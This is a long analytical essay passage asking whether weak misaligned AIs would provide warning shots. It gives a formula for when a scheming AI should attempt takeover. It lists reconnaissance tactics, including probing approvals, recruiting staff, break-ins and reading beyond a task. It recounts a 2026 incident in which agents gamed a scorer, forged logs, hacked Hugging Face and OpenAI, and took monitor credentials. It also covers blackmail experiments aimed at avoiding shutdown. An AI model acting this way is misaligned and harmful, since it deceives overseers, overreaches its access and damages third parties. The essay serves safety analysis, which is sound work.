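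The weakest input is the hours themselves. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and wondered whether the concept would still mean much by then. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, unlike an hour of debugging, which five people can't usefully split because each step depends on the one before. If AI managers can divide up the work and keep good records, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

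A plan to gain power may be harder to divide among agents than software is. A finance ministry's action on Tuesday can change what the planner should tell a bank on Wednesday, and an agent that knows only its own part of the plan would send the wrong message. In that respect the plan resembles the hour of debugging, except that it lasts a year.

Forecasters have had trouble using time horizons even for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would, so the forecasters now rely more on how much AI speeds up engineers. Their dates had depended heavily on the choice of threshold. In an earlier version of the forecast, which AI Futures Project discusses, changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date of full coding automation from June to October 2028. Adopting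 a colleague's higher threshold as well moved it to December 2029.

The thresholds for dangerous planning are far less certain than that. Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon on software has only a 4-hour horizon on planning that depends on how people react. On the fast trend it would then need about 29 months to reach 1,000 hours, and the lead of almost a year over broad access would be gone. METR's two judgment tasks are the closest evidence on the size of this gap, but they can't show whether it is a factor of two or a factor of a hundred.

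## What a capable planner without knowledge would do

Suppose planning ability comes first. A misaligned AI can plan well enough to be dangerous while knowing very little about the institutions in its way, like the second AI in the budget story just before it sends its three-page letter to the wrong executive. It could hold the letter back until somebody connects it to the company's mail. It could send the letter now, because its developer may replace it next month. Or it could try to find out who really approves spending. The hopeful argument works only if the AI sends the letter, or at least gives itself away while looking for a better plan.

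### Waiting for access

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contains the best-known argument for waiting. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians because their software misjudges the situation. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more capable system in a closed environment, sees its behaviour steadily improve, and releases it. The system had cooperated only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests can't rule it out, because a patient system with the wrong goals would behave just like one with the right goals until it attacked.

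Bostrom describes an AI that waits until it is strong enough to act, but an AI could also wait until it knows enough. When a finance team connects an assistant to its approval queue, it will choose one that has summarised mail reliably for six months. If an AI without that knowledge did such work for a year, it would end up with the same records as an informed one, and nobody would have seen it fail.

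A model that waits for a chance to take power may also never get one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary model of March 2028, CoCo-Q, that wants to take power but knows it couldn't even take over its own developer. It finds several security holes in its data centre, but it can't turn any of them into a plan worth the risk of getting caught. It does its work, apart from some quiet sabotage of safety research. Its developer then replaces it without learning that it was misaligned, and its successor takes over.

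An in-place upgrade would pass the AI's access to the next model, so a planner that spends a year earning a company's trust may be earning it for its replacement. That helps the planner only if the replacement has similar goals.

Bostrom considers an AI in this position. If it expects its programmers to give the next system a similar goal, it may not mind being shut down. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more. Such a failure would be worse than no warning, because people would draw the wrong lesson from it.

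A successor is far from certain to share the AI's goals. Redwood Research thinks similar training might produce similar goals by default, but not if the AI cares specifically about its own survival. Developers can also deliberately vary the training data between models. An AI that tried to shape its successor's training would have to instill the goals it intended, which its own developer failed to do, and it would have to work in secret with less feedback. A later AI might reward an earlier one for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question posted on an online forum, argues that if developers can make each model's goals different with modest changes, a weak AI that knows this should "shoot its shot while it can".

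### How long a wait pays

The choice between waiting and acting comes down to two rates. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt would succeed if the AI made it after *t* months. This rises as institutions connect the AI to more of their records. Let *h* be the monthly risk that the AI loses its opportunity first, because its developer retrains it, retires it or discovers its plans. The chance that it still has the opportunity after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), so a plan to act in month *t* has an overall chance of success of

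*p*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to act:

*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) = *h*

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the AI's chance of success. If the chance is 20% and rises by one percentage point a month, it is growing by 5% a month. Waiting is then worthwhile if the monthly risk is 2%, but not if it is 15%.

Suppose *p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.05*t*), so that each month removes about a twentieth of the remaining chance of failure. The rule then gives *t* = 20 × ln(1 + 0.05/*h*). If the developer replaces its models often and *h* is 0.15, the AI acts after about 6 months, when an attempt has a 25% chance of working. If the developer replaces them less often and *h* is 0.02, the AI waits about 25 months, when the chance is 71%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how strongly the decision depends on the AI's risk of being replaced.

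| Situation | Acts after | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.15 | 6 months | 25% |
| *h* = 0.15, but four in five replacements share its goals and take over its access | 20 months | 63% |
| *h* = 0.15, and cooperating is worth a fifth as much as success | 10 months | 40% |
| *h* = 0.02 | 25 months | 71% |
| *h* = 0.02, and training erodes its goals by 5% a month | 11 months | 42% |

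An AI loses less by waiting if its successor will have the same goals. If four in five replacements carry on where the AI stopped, only one in five counts as a loss, so *h* falls from 0.15 to 0.03. If every replacement did, the AI would have no reason to hurry. Changes to the AI's own goals have the opposite effect. If its developer keeps training it, next year's version may care about something slightly different, which the current version would see as another way of losing the opportunity.

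An AI also waits longer to make its attempt if cooperating would get it a good outcome. Suppose an AI that never makes an attempt gets an outcome worth *c*, even if its developer replaces it, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0. The rule then becomes *p*′/(*p* − *c*) = *h*. An AI whose chance of success never rises above *c* never makes an attempt.

Recent releases suggest that *h* could be high. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were each OpenAI's newest public model for only about two months. If replacement always ended the opportunity, *h* would be about 0.5, and the AI in the example would act within two months at odds of 9%. But providers often keep older models in service after replacing them, and an old model that keeps a few accounts has lost only part of its opportunity.

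Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses a similar model but concludes that an AI should seize control either immediately or never. At each step, the AI earns a fixed reward and runs a fixed risk that people shut it down, unless it gives up a one-off amount of reward to seize control. If the risk is 1% per step and the AI values each step at 99% of the one before, complying is worth about 50 steps of reward, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the amount given up. The AI should therefore seize control immediately if that amount is below about 49 steps of reward, and otherwise never. Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, so the AI gains nothing by learning more, whereas an ignorant planner may gain a great deal. A planner that expects no further access is closer to Saklakov's case, because its chance of success has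 stopped rising.

Overconfidence makes a planner act too early if it leads the planner to think it has little left to learn. A planner that always thinks its chance of success is double what it really is would still act in the same month, because the factor cancels out of *p*′/*p*. But suppose *h* is 0.02 and the AI believes its knowledge is growing four times as fast as it really is. It acts after 12 months, when it thinks its chance is 91% but the real figure is 45%. An AI could easily make this mistake if it read a company's purchasing policy and took it for a description of how the company actually buys things.

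### What the planner would give up

The waiting rule assumes that the AI wants power enough to try for it at some point. Carlsmith examines when that is true in *Does scheming lead to adequate future empowerment?*, part of his longer report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training to gain power later, so his analysis also addresses whether an AI would benefit from waiting.

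Carlsmith's main example is a GPT-6 that cannot escape its developer's control, followed a year later by GPT-7 and a year after that by GPT-8, which can escape. (He wrote this in 2023, and the names don't refer to OpenAI's current models.) Even if GPT-6 keeps its goals fully intact through training, that only helps if GPT-8 ends up with the same goals. GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's training while being monitored, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8.

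The AI also has to be patient. If it cares only about the next six months, an escape a year away is worth nothing to it. And it has to expect a reasonable share of any power gained. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier laboratory that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then, many AI systems with different values may be competing for power, and this model might get none.

How much the AI wants also matters. If it values every paperclip equally, it will choose a tiny chance of making 10^70 of them over the dozen it could make before its developers catch it. If it mainly wants at least one paperclip, it would do better to make one now. Carlsmith points out that most people would find a president's powers useful but don't run for the office, because running takes a lot of effort and usually fails. He thinks writers on AI risk often skip this step because they picture an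 AI so strong that it could take power with almost no effort. An AI that doesn't know who approves a $36,000 renewal couldn't take power that easily.

An AI with modest or impatient goals might therefore misbehave early and openly, though perhaps only by slacking off or taking a little extra computing time. Training this behaviour away could leave only the patient systems.

Developers could try to make cooperation more attractive to AI systems. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) begins with an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values all resources equally. To make cooperation the better option, people would have to promise it more than half of the universe. They can't give up that much, and the AI wouldn't believe the promise. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. These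 systems would then take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, and would prefer a small, reliable salary to a risky rebellion.

An AI might value *x* dollars at 1 − e^(−*x*/100). A salary worth $800 in total would then give it 99.97% of the most value it could get, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than that. On the curve in the worked example, that takes more than 13 years. If it thought there was only a 90% chance that people would pay, the threshold would fall to about 90%, which it would reach in just under four years. Ignorance keeps the AI's chance of success low, so a less generous or less credible offer is enough to keep it from rebelling.

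It is unclear whether training can produce such an AI. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains a model to choose cautiously between bets using a written description of the desired character, with no labelled examples. This works about as well as other methods, or better. But a rebellion is very different from a $40 bet, and Elliott Thornley describes the results of small experiments on moving from low to high stakes as good but far from perfect. An AI may also doubt that the offer is real. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick their models into revealing misalignment, so the models have reason to be wary. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can check and complete soon.

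In the *Risk-Averse AIs* discussion on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that AI takeover attempts with very little chance of success could be good for humanity, because people would catch the AI and take the danger seriously. Cautious systems might make no attempt until a later one succeeds. Thornley replies that an AI would need at least about a 1% chance of success to bother trying, which is a lot to risk, and that only an attempt that got quite far would convince anybody. Even then, people could dismiss it as one company's mistake. Greenblatt agrees that they might, but thinks that "the AI tried to take over and failed" would still be far more persuasive than complicated laboratory evidence. He would probably choose cautious systems overall, with some risk-taking ones for experiments.

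### The first attack may come from the worst planner

The discussion so far has assumed a single planner. If there are many, people may get a warning even if nearly all the planners wait. titotal (2024) makes this argument with a simulation in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player charges at the monsters while the rest of the team is still discussing tactics.

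In the simulation, a thousand AI systems secretly plan to take over. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for a given chance of victory, such as 80%, and attacks after that many years. The correct number is 10, and the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Most guesses are reasonable, but the timing of the first attack depends on the lowest one. In repeated runs, the first attack typically came around year 3.8 and never close to year 10.

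With only ten systems, the first attack typically comes around year 7.5 and is still almost never late enough. With three, titotal finds a decent chance that it comes on time and an equal chance that it comes four or more years too early. The second estimate looks too high. Each system has an even chance of guessing 10 years or more, so there is a 12.5% chance that all three do. The same distribution gives about a 7% chance that the lowest guess is 6 years or less.

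titotal also simulated successive releases over five years. The preparation that a system really needs falls from 10 years to 1 as models improve, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from 3 years to 1. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature. The early models are the worst forecasters, and they also have a head start.

In another version, the AI wins. Models are released over 50 years, during which the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation of their guesses about it falls from 10 years to 0.1. The early models' guesses are badly wrong, but even the most optimistic are so long that a later, better model is ready first. When titotal lowered the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. So weak planners provide a warning only if they think they are close to winning.

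A planner that hasn't seen how institutions work will make larger errors about how hard they are to beat, and larger errors make the first attack come earlier. With ten systems, raising the standard deviation from 2 years to 3 moves the average date of the first attack from about year 7 to about year 5½.

titotal draws each system's error independently, and this is the most doubtful part of the simulation. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If they shared their errors completely, a thousand copies would amount to one guess, which is high enough half the time. If 90% of the variance were common to all of them, the first attack would come around year 8 on average, and about one run in seven would have no premature attack. Copies do work in different sessions and read different files, so their errors won't match exactly.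 One copy might find a document that makes the company look careless.

Models from different developers are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, and each version resembles the one before. The small simulations are probably closer to the real situation than the one with a thousand systems. Shared errors also mean that if a model is overconfident, many of its copies may attack early and in the same week, which would be easy to notice and perhaps hard to stop.

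An AI could also allow for its own uncertainty and wait until victory looked almost certain. titotal replies that not every AI will be so careful, and that a weak system that expects to be replaced has more reason to gamble. The first attack might also be so inept that people laugh at it, but titotal thinks a series of attacks, each a little better than the last, would make them take the threat seriously.

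### Too weak to alarm anyone, too strong to fail

Pessimists reply that there may be hardly any time for such a series. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI that makes clumsy mistakes is too weak to frighten most people, and that one capable of defeating humanity doesn't make such mistakes. They see no reason to expect harm to grow smoothly as AI becomes more capable. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

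The argument also depends on what the AI would choose to do. Suppose there is a range of ability in which an AI could do frightening damage but would probably fail to take over. An AI in that range would be clever enough to realize this, so it would wait until it was more capable. If the range is narrow and the AI has a strong reason to wait, a failed takeover would be very unlikely.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the first part in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He expects AI to advance continuously, with many accidents and harmful outcomes well before any system has the intelligence, misalignment and unmonitored power to defeat everyone. An AI that embezzled from its company or threatened a user would alarm people, even if it hadn't attempted a takeover and was nowhere near controlling a country. titotal adds that far more people would like to seize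 a company or a small state than the whole world, and that AI will be able to help with these smaller goals much sooner.

This reply works best if people generalise from particular incidents. A fraud by an accounting agent may lead only to better controls on accounting agents. It may also take something close to an attempted takeover to persuade those who are still sceptical, and the range in which that could happen is narrower.

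A planner's ignorance should widen the range between the ability needed to cause alarm and the ability needed to succeed, because it raises the second much more than the first. The previous section used an illustrative rule in which danger begins when the time horizon multiplied by the access share reaches 500 hours. If we also assume that an attempt becomes alarming at a horizon of 200 hours, whatever the access, the range is 200 to 1,000 hours for an AI with access to half of the important institutions and 200 to 5,000 hours for one with access to a tenth. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, crossing the range takes about 8 months in the first case and 17 in the second.

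Suppose that three developers each release a model every three months, and that each model in the range has a one-in-ten chance of making a premature attempt. About 8 models would fall in the shorter range and 17 in the longer one, so the chance of at least one attempt would rise from 57% to 83%. The one-in-ten figure is invented and the models' errors would not be independent, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, even a narrow range of ability can include quite a few models.

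Ignorance also weakens the argument about choice. A planner has to estimate its chance of success to know that it is still in the range, and that estimate depends on facts it lacks, such as whether the cloud provider has a fraud desk. It could wrongly conclude that it had left the range, or it could notice how uncertain it was and decide to learn more before doing anything else.

### Finding out first

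A planner that recognises its own ignorance has good reason to take risks to reduce it. Suppose the AI's letter has a 20% chance of working, and a plan based on a year of approval records would have a 70% chance. Let *d* be the risk that people catch the AI while it gets the records, and assume that being caught would end any chance of success. Getting the records first is better whenever (1 − *d*) × 0.7 is greater than 0.2, which is true for any *d* below about 71%. The AI should therefore get the records before it sends the letter, even if the risk of being caught is as high as 70%.

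A capable planner that doesn't know how an institution works can start by asking its staff. An assistant that helps with purchases has an ordinary reason to ask the finance office who approves a cloud renewal. The question stays in somebody's mailbox but looks routine. Thirty questions about approval limits, holiday cover and dormant projects would form a pattern, but only someone who compared them would see it. The answers may not be much use, though, because people asked about their habits tend to describe the rule, and some may not be aware of their habits. The finance office would probably quote the written policy, which requires two signatures.

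Experiments reveal habits more directly. The AI could file a $400 request with one signature, then one for $4,000, and note which pass and how quickly. But every request leaves a permanent entry in the purchasing system, and odd ones prompt questions. titotal observes that many of the facts a takeover depends on can't be known without massive experimentation, which risks exposure. Experiments are also slow when people have to respond. To learn what happens to the queue in August, the AI has to wait until August, while *h* continues to run. And some reactions can't be tested on a small scale, since the AI can't learn from a $400 request how a government would respond to an attempt to seize power.

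Other knowledge exists only in people's heads, and a recruited employee could supply it. Over a few friendly messages, a clerk could mention that the deputy approves everything on Friday afternoons. Redwood Research lists influencing employees and working with spies among the things an early misaligned AI might try. But a person remembers the conversation and may report it, as employees often do with fraud. The AI could hide its purpose by posing as an auditor or a consultant, but the clerk might then discover the false identity.

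Breaking in would yield the most information. One copied mailbox contains the sixty old renewals, the controller's absences and the number of the dormant cost centre. Breaking in also depends on technical skill, where AI is strongest. OpenAI's agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face in July mainly to learn how their test was scored. An intrusion leaves login records and unusual network traffic, and it may set off an alarm the same night. But the people who see the alarm will probably suspect a human criminal first, as ROME's developers did.

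An AI that already has an account can gather information less noticeably by reading more than its task requires. If an employee asks it to summarise last month's cloud costs, it can also open two years of approvals, and at many companies the audit log will record every file under the employee's name. To catch this, someone would have to ask why a cost summary required sixty old renewals.

A plan to learn the controller's habits might also appear in the AI's written reasoning before the AI has asked anyone anything. OpenAI monitors this reasoning for its strongest internal models. Even a planner that only waits could reveal itself this way, if it writes down its reasons and somebody reads them.

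For the hopeful argument, this means the first visible mistake is more likely to be a clumsy search for information than a failed attempt to take power. It would come earlier and do less harm. It would also be harder to understand, because stolen emails don't reveal why the thief wanted them. A company that found the break-in might change its passwords, report a cyberattack and leave the AI in place.

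## What happened when agents acted on a false picture of an institution

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents decided that they were missing some information and broke into another company to look for it. They were wrong about how OpenAI worked, specifically the system it used to mark their work. Nobody has found evidence that they were trying to seize power, but they were skilled and worked together for days, so the episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of what a planner does when it misunderstands an institution.

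### Fooling an examiner that did not exist

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data as proof of success. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

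OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

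Within hours, the agents could work out the correct answer to any task without solving it. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a model would then check the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. The AI in the budget story made the same kind of mistake when it relied on a published purchasing policy.

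The agents then spent days trying to fool the imaginary examiner. They looked for ways to swap in easier targets, falsify their own records or tamper with the marking. One agent took over much of the coordination and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. For example, an agent near the end of its budget might agree to fail its task if this gave the others a clue about the scorer. One such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agents also hoped to learn whether a submitted answer had passed, but Wijk and colleagues found no experiment that revealed this.

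The agents' interest in Hugging Face grew out of this work. The company hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, hundreds of them stopped what they were doing and joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 were interested in the scorer, and that interest was the main motive for around 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts.

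OpenAI's report offers a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' account better fits the fact that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, although the investigators didn't have time to check the 100 classifications closely. The coordinating agent also hoped, more ambitiously, that Hugging Face's computers might be involved in running the test. It seemed to lose interest after the agents it sent to look found no connection.

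### What the missing knowledge changed

An agent that knew how OpenAI marked the test would have submitted its answer on the first evening. OpenAI would have recorded an inflated score, and Hugging Face would have had nothing to notice. Because the agents didn't know how the test was marked, their plan failed to achieve its purpose and made their fraud visible, much as the hopeful argument predicts.

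But the agents' ignorance also led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with their marks, because they thought it might hold a fact they lacked. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A planner's ignorance about one institution can therefore protect that institution while making the planner more dangerous to others. The break-in also supports the idea that a planner's first visible mistake will be a clumsy search for information.

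The agents' mistakes follow the pattern in the planning measurements. They made rapid progress wherever they could check immediately, by computer, whether something had worked. They did badly at judging what an examiner would do, where they got almost no feedback. One group tried to predict when their machines would restart, and another agent announced a schedule on very little evidence. The others soon corrected it when its forecast failed. Nobody corrected the belief about the scorer, because no result ever contradicted it.

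### Who noticed, and when

People saw parts of the problem for almost two months before anyone connected them. The dates below come from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Agents were still using a message board a month later |
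| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call staff | Suspicious network activity by agents taking ExploitGym | Staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders, after the shared service crashed | Agents had gained administrator control of the service | OpenAI replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | It shut the agents out and published a notice on 16 July |
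| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's notice | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity on its own systems | It began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the agents' developer, OpenAI, did. It used AI to sort through its security signals and more AI agents to reconstruct over 17,000 recorded events in hours. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. In its notice, the company considered two explanations, a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely available one without any, and treated the agents as an attacker's tools. It reported the intrusion to the police and advised its users to replace their access keys. If OpenAI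 had not had a second problem on its own computers, people might have gone on believing for some time that a criminal was responsible. They might still have found out, because OpenAI's name also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

OpenAI's staff had better clues and still missed the pattern. They treated the June and July alerts as security problems, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how important the agents' messages to each other were. Much of the evidence was in plain words. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor that can spot trouble in one agent's reasoning is very different from an alarm that works across millions of agents. OpenAI replies that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would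 have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but it wasn't running in these tests.

None of the agents warned anybody either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human. One thought that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Another saw no way to report anything and didn't look for one. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but one agent refused to join the attack. In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a different agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person.

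### The second break-in

On 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own research computers. Axios reports that they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to detect them. In a separate test that day, another unreleased model from the same family as Astra found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access again. OpenAI later disclosed that five agents, building on other agents' work, had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

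The agents now had the kind of information that earlier agents had hoped to find at Hugging Face, and they had taken it from the company that wrote it. The second model's success also shows that separate sessions can pool knowledge without a developer's help, since these agents built their own shared store and a different model used part of it. However, the second break-in set off the alarm that finally led OpenAI to discover the first.

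### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues studied the period up to 13 July, and almost all of their records date from its last week. Their remit excluded the training that shaped the agents' behaviour, the break-in at OpenAI and the company's own investigation. They could not question the research model that did most of the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

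The investigators' first set of about 285 records turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had a bit over 90%, but many records still lacked small pieces. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was, so they don't know how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

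There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to search it. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

At least 96 of the records, or about 7%, were also false. In each, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may be about different logs.

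### A takeover in miniature, or a very determined exam cheat?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. This time, hundreds of agents pursued projects that outlasted any one of them, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Cotra judges this to be more than half of the way from the earlier cheating to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation at their developer. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work.

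She is doubtful about future warnings because these agents aimed their false records at an automated scorer and hardly thought about human readers. Agents worried about human investigators could have used the same methods to deceive them, and might have left much less to find. In that sense, the agents' false picture also helped people by leading the agents to hide from the scorer rather than from investigators.

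Others see a less sinister motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating on a test in a rare combination of circumstances: the tasks were impossible, the model had been trained not to give up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. OpenAI found in later experiments that the tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do.

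The agents' reactions to losing access support this reading. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance and decided to wait. Another only told the group that a key no longer worked. A planner that valued access for its own sake would probably have reacted with more alarm. Many of the agents did want access in general, and 66 of the 100 in the sample were interested in shared computing systems or credentials, but they appear to have wanted these things for the sake of their marks.

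That motive is only partly comforting. Carlsmith's argument never required an AI to want power for its own sake, and these agents acquired a good deal of it in pursuit of a test score. The case is much weaker evidence about patience, because an agent whose task ends in a few days has little reason to wait a year for better access. We therefore can't infer much from its haste about a planner with longer-term goals. Cotra's "more than half" is also a judgement, not based on any measured scale. The attack does establish that agents with a narrow goal can carry out a large joint operation that nobody asked for, and can do so on a mistaken assumption.

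### Models that had the inside information

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave a model control of a fictional company's email account and instructed it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers never suggested blackmail, but the model could attempt it because it could send emails.

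The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models still did so when the researchers removed either the threat of replacement or the conflict with the model's goal. Explicit instructions against such behaviour greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

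This plan needed only one private fact and one message, without any hacking, teamwork or days of experiments. It would also have been harder to detect from outside than the attack on Hugging Face, because the only person who received the threat had a strong reason to keep it secret.

But the scenario made blackmail unusually easy to think of. The two facts it required were close together in a short set of emails, and the researchers had closed off most gentler ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic acknowledged both problems, and had seen no such behaviour in real use. In a real mailbox, the same two facts might be scattered among 10,000 unrelated messages, and a model would first have to find and connect them. The blackmail rate also varied with what the model wrote about its situation. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5%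 of the time when it stated that it was in a test. This could mean that the average rate understates the danger, or that what a model writes about the situation is partly an excuse for what it has already decided to do.

Later Claude models did far better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never blackmailed anyone in the published scenarios. It was also much more likely than earlier models to write that a situation looked like a test, and it behaved somewhat worse when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs of that suspicion. The improvement is therefore probably real but smaller than the scores imply.

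The experiments show that some models would use inside knowledge against a person when they had a reason to. They don't measure how much the knowledge helped, because no equally motivated model was tested without it. The July attack shows a great deal of activity by agents that didn't know how OpenAI would mark them, but nobody ran the same test with agents that did. Together, the two cases suggest that agents with inside knowledge can misbehave briefly and privately, while agents without it misbehave at length and noisily. This is only a suggestion, because the models, goals and settings were so different.

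### Did it work as a warning shot?

In response to the attack, Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. CyberScoop lists further changes, including tighter network limits, alerts to staff within 30 minutes and an automatic pause if nobody resolves a problem. These are the clearest effects of the attack, because OpenAI's report presents them as its response.

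Outside pressure probably affected how much the public learned. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI published it on 26 August, the same day as the independent investigation. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the attack prompted them to look for such incidents or to disclose them.

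State officials cited the attack directly in their legal actions against OpenAI. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Küsters argues that the European Union's AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Congress had passed no law in response by early December. Proposals to slow AI development multiplied during the autumn, but the increase can't be attributed to the attack alone, because models were also improving quickly and causing other problems.

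Commentators drew different lessons from the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presents it mainly as a warning to those who defend hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers. That lesson is sensible, but it leads to better security without explaining why the agents attacked. The same article notes that OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington that week to press for a fast rollout of the company's latest model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticizes how few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a shift in the mood around AI policy and discusses why this case had such an effect when little about it was new. One likely reason is that the attack had an outside victim, which published its own account before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

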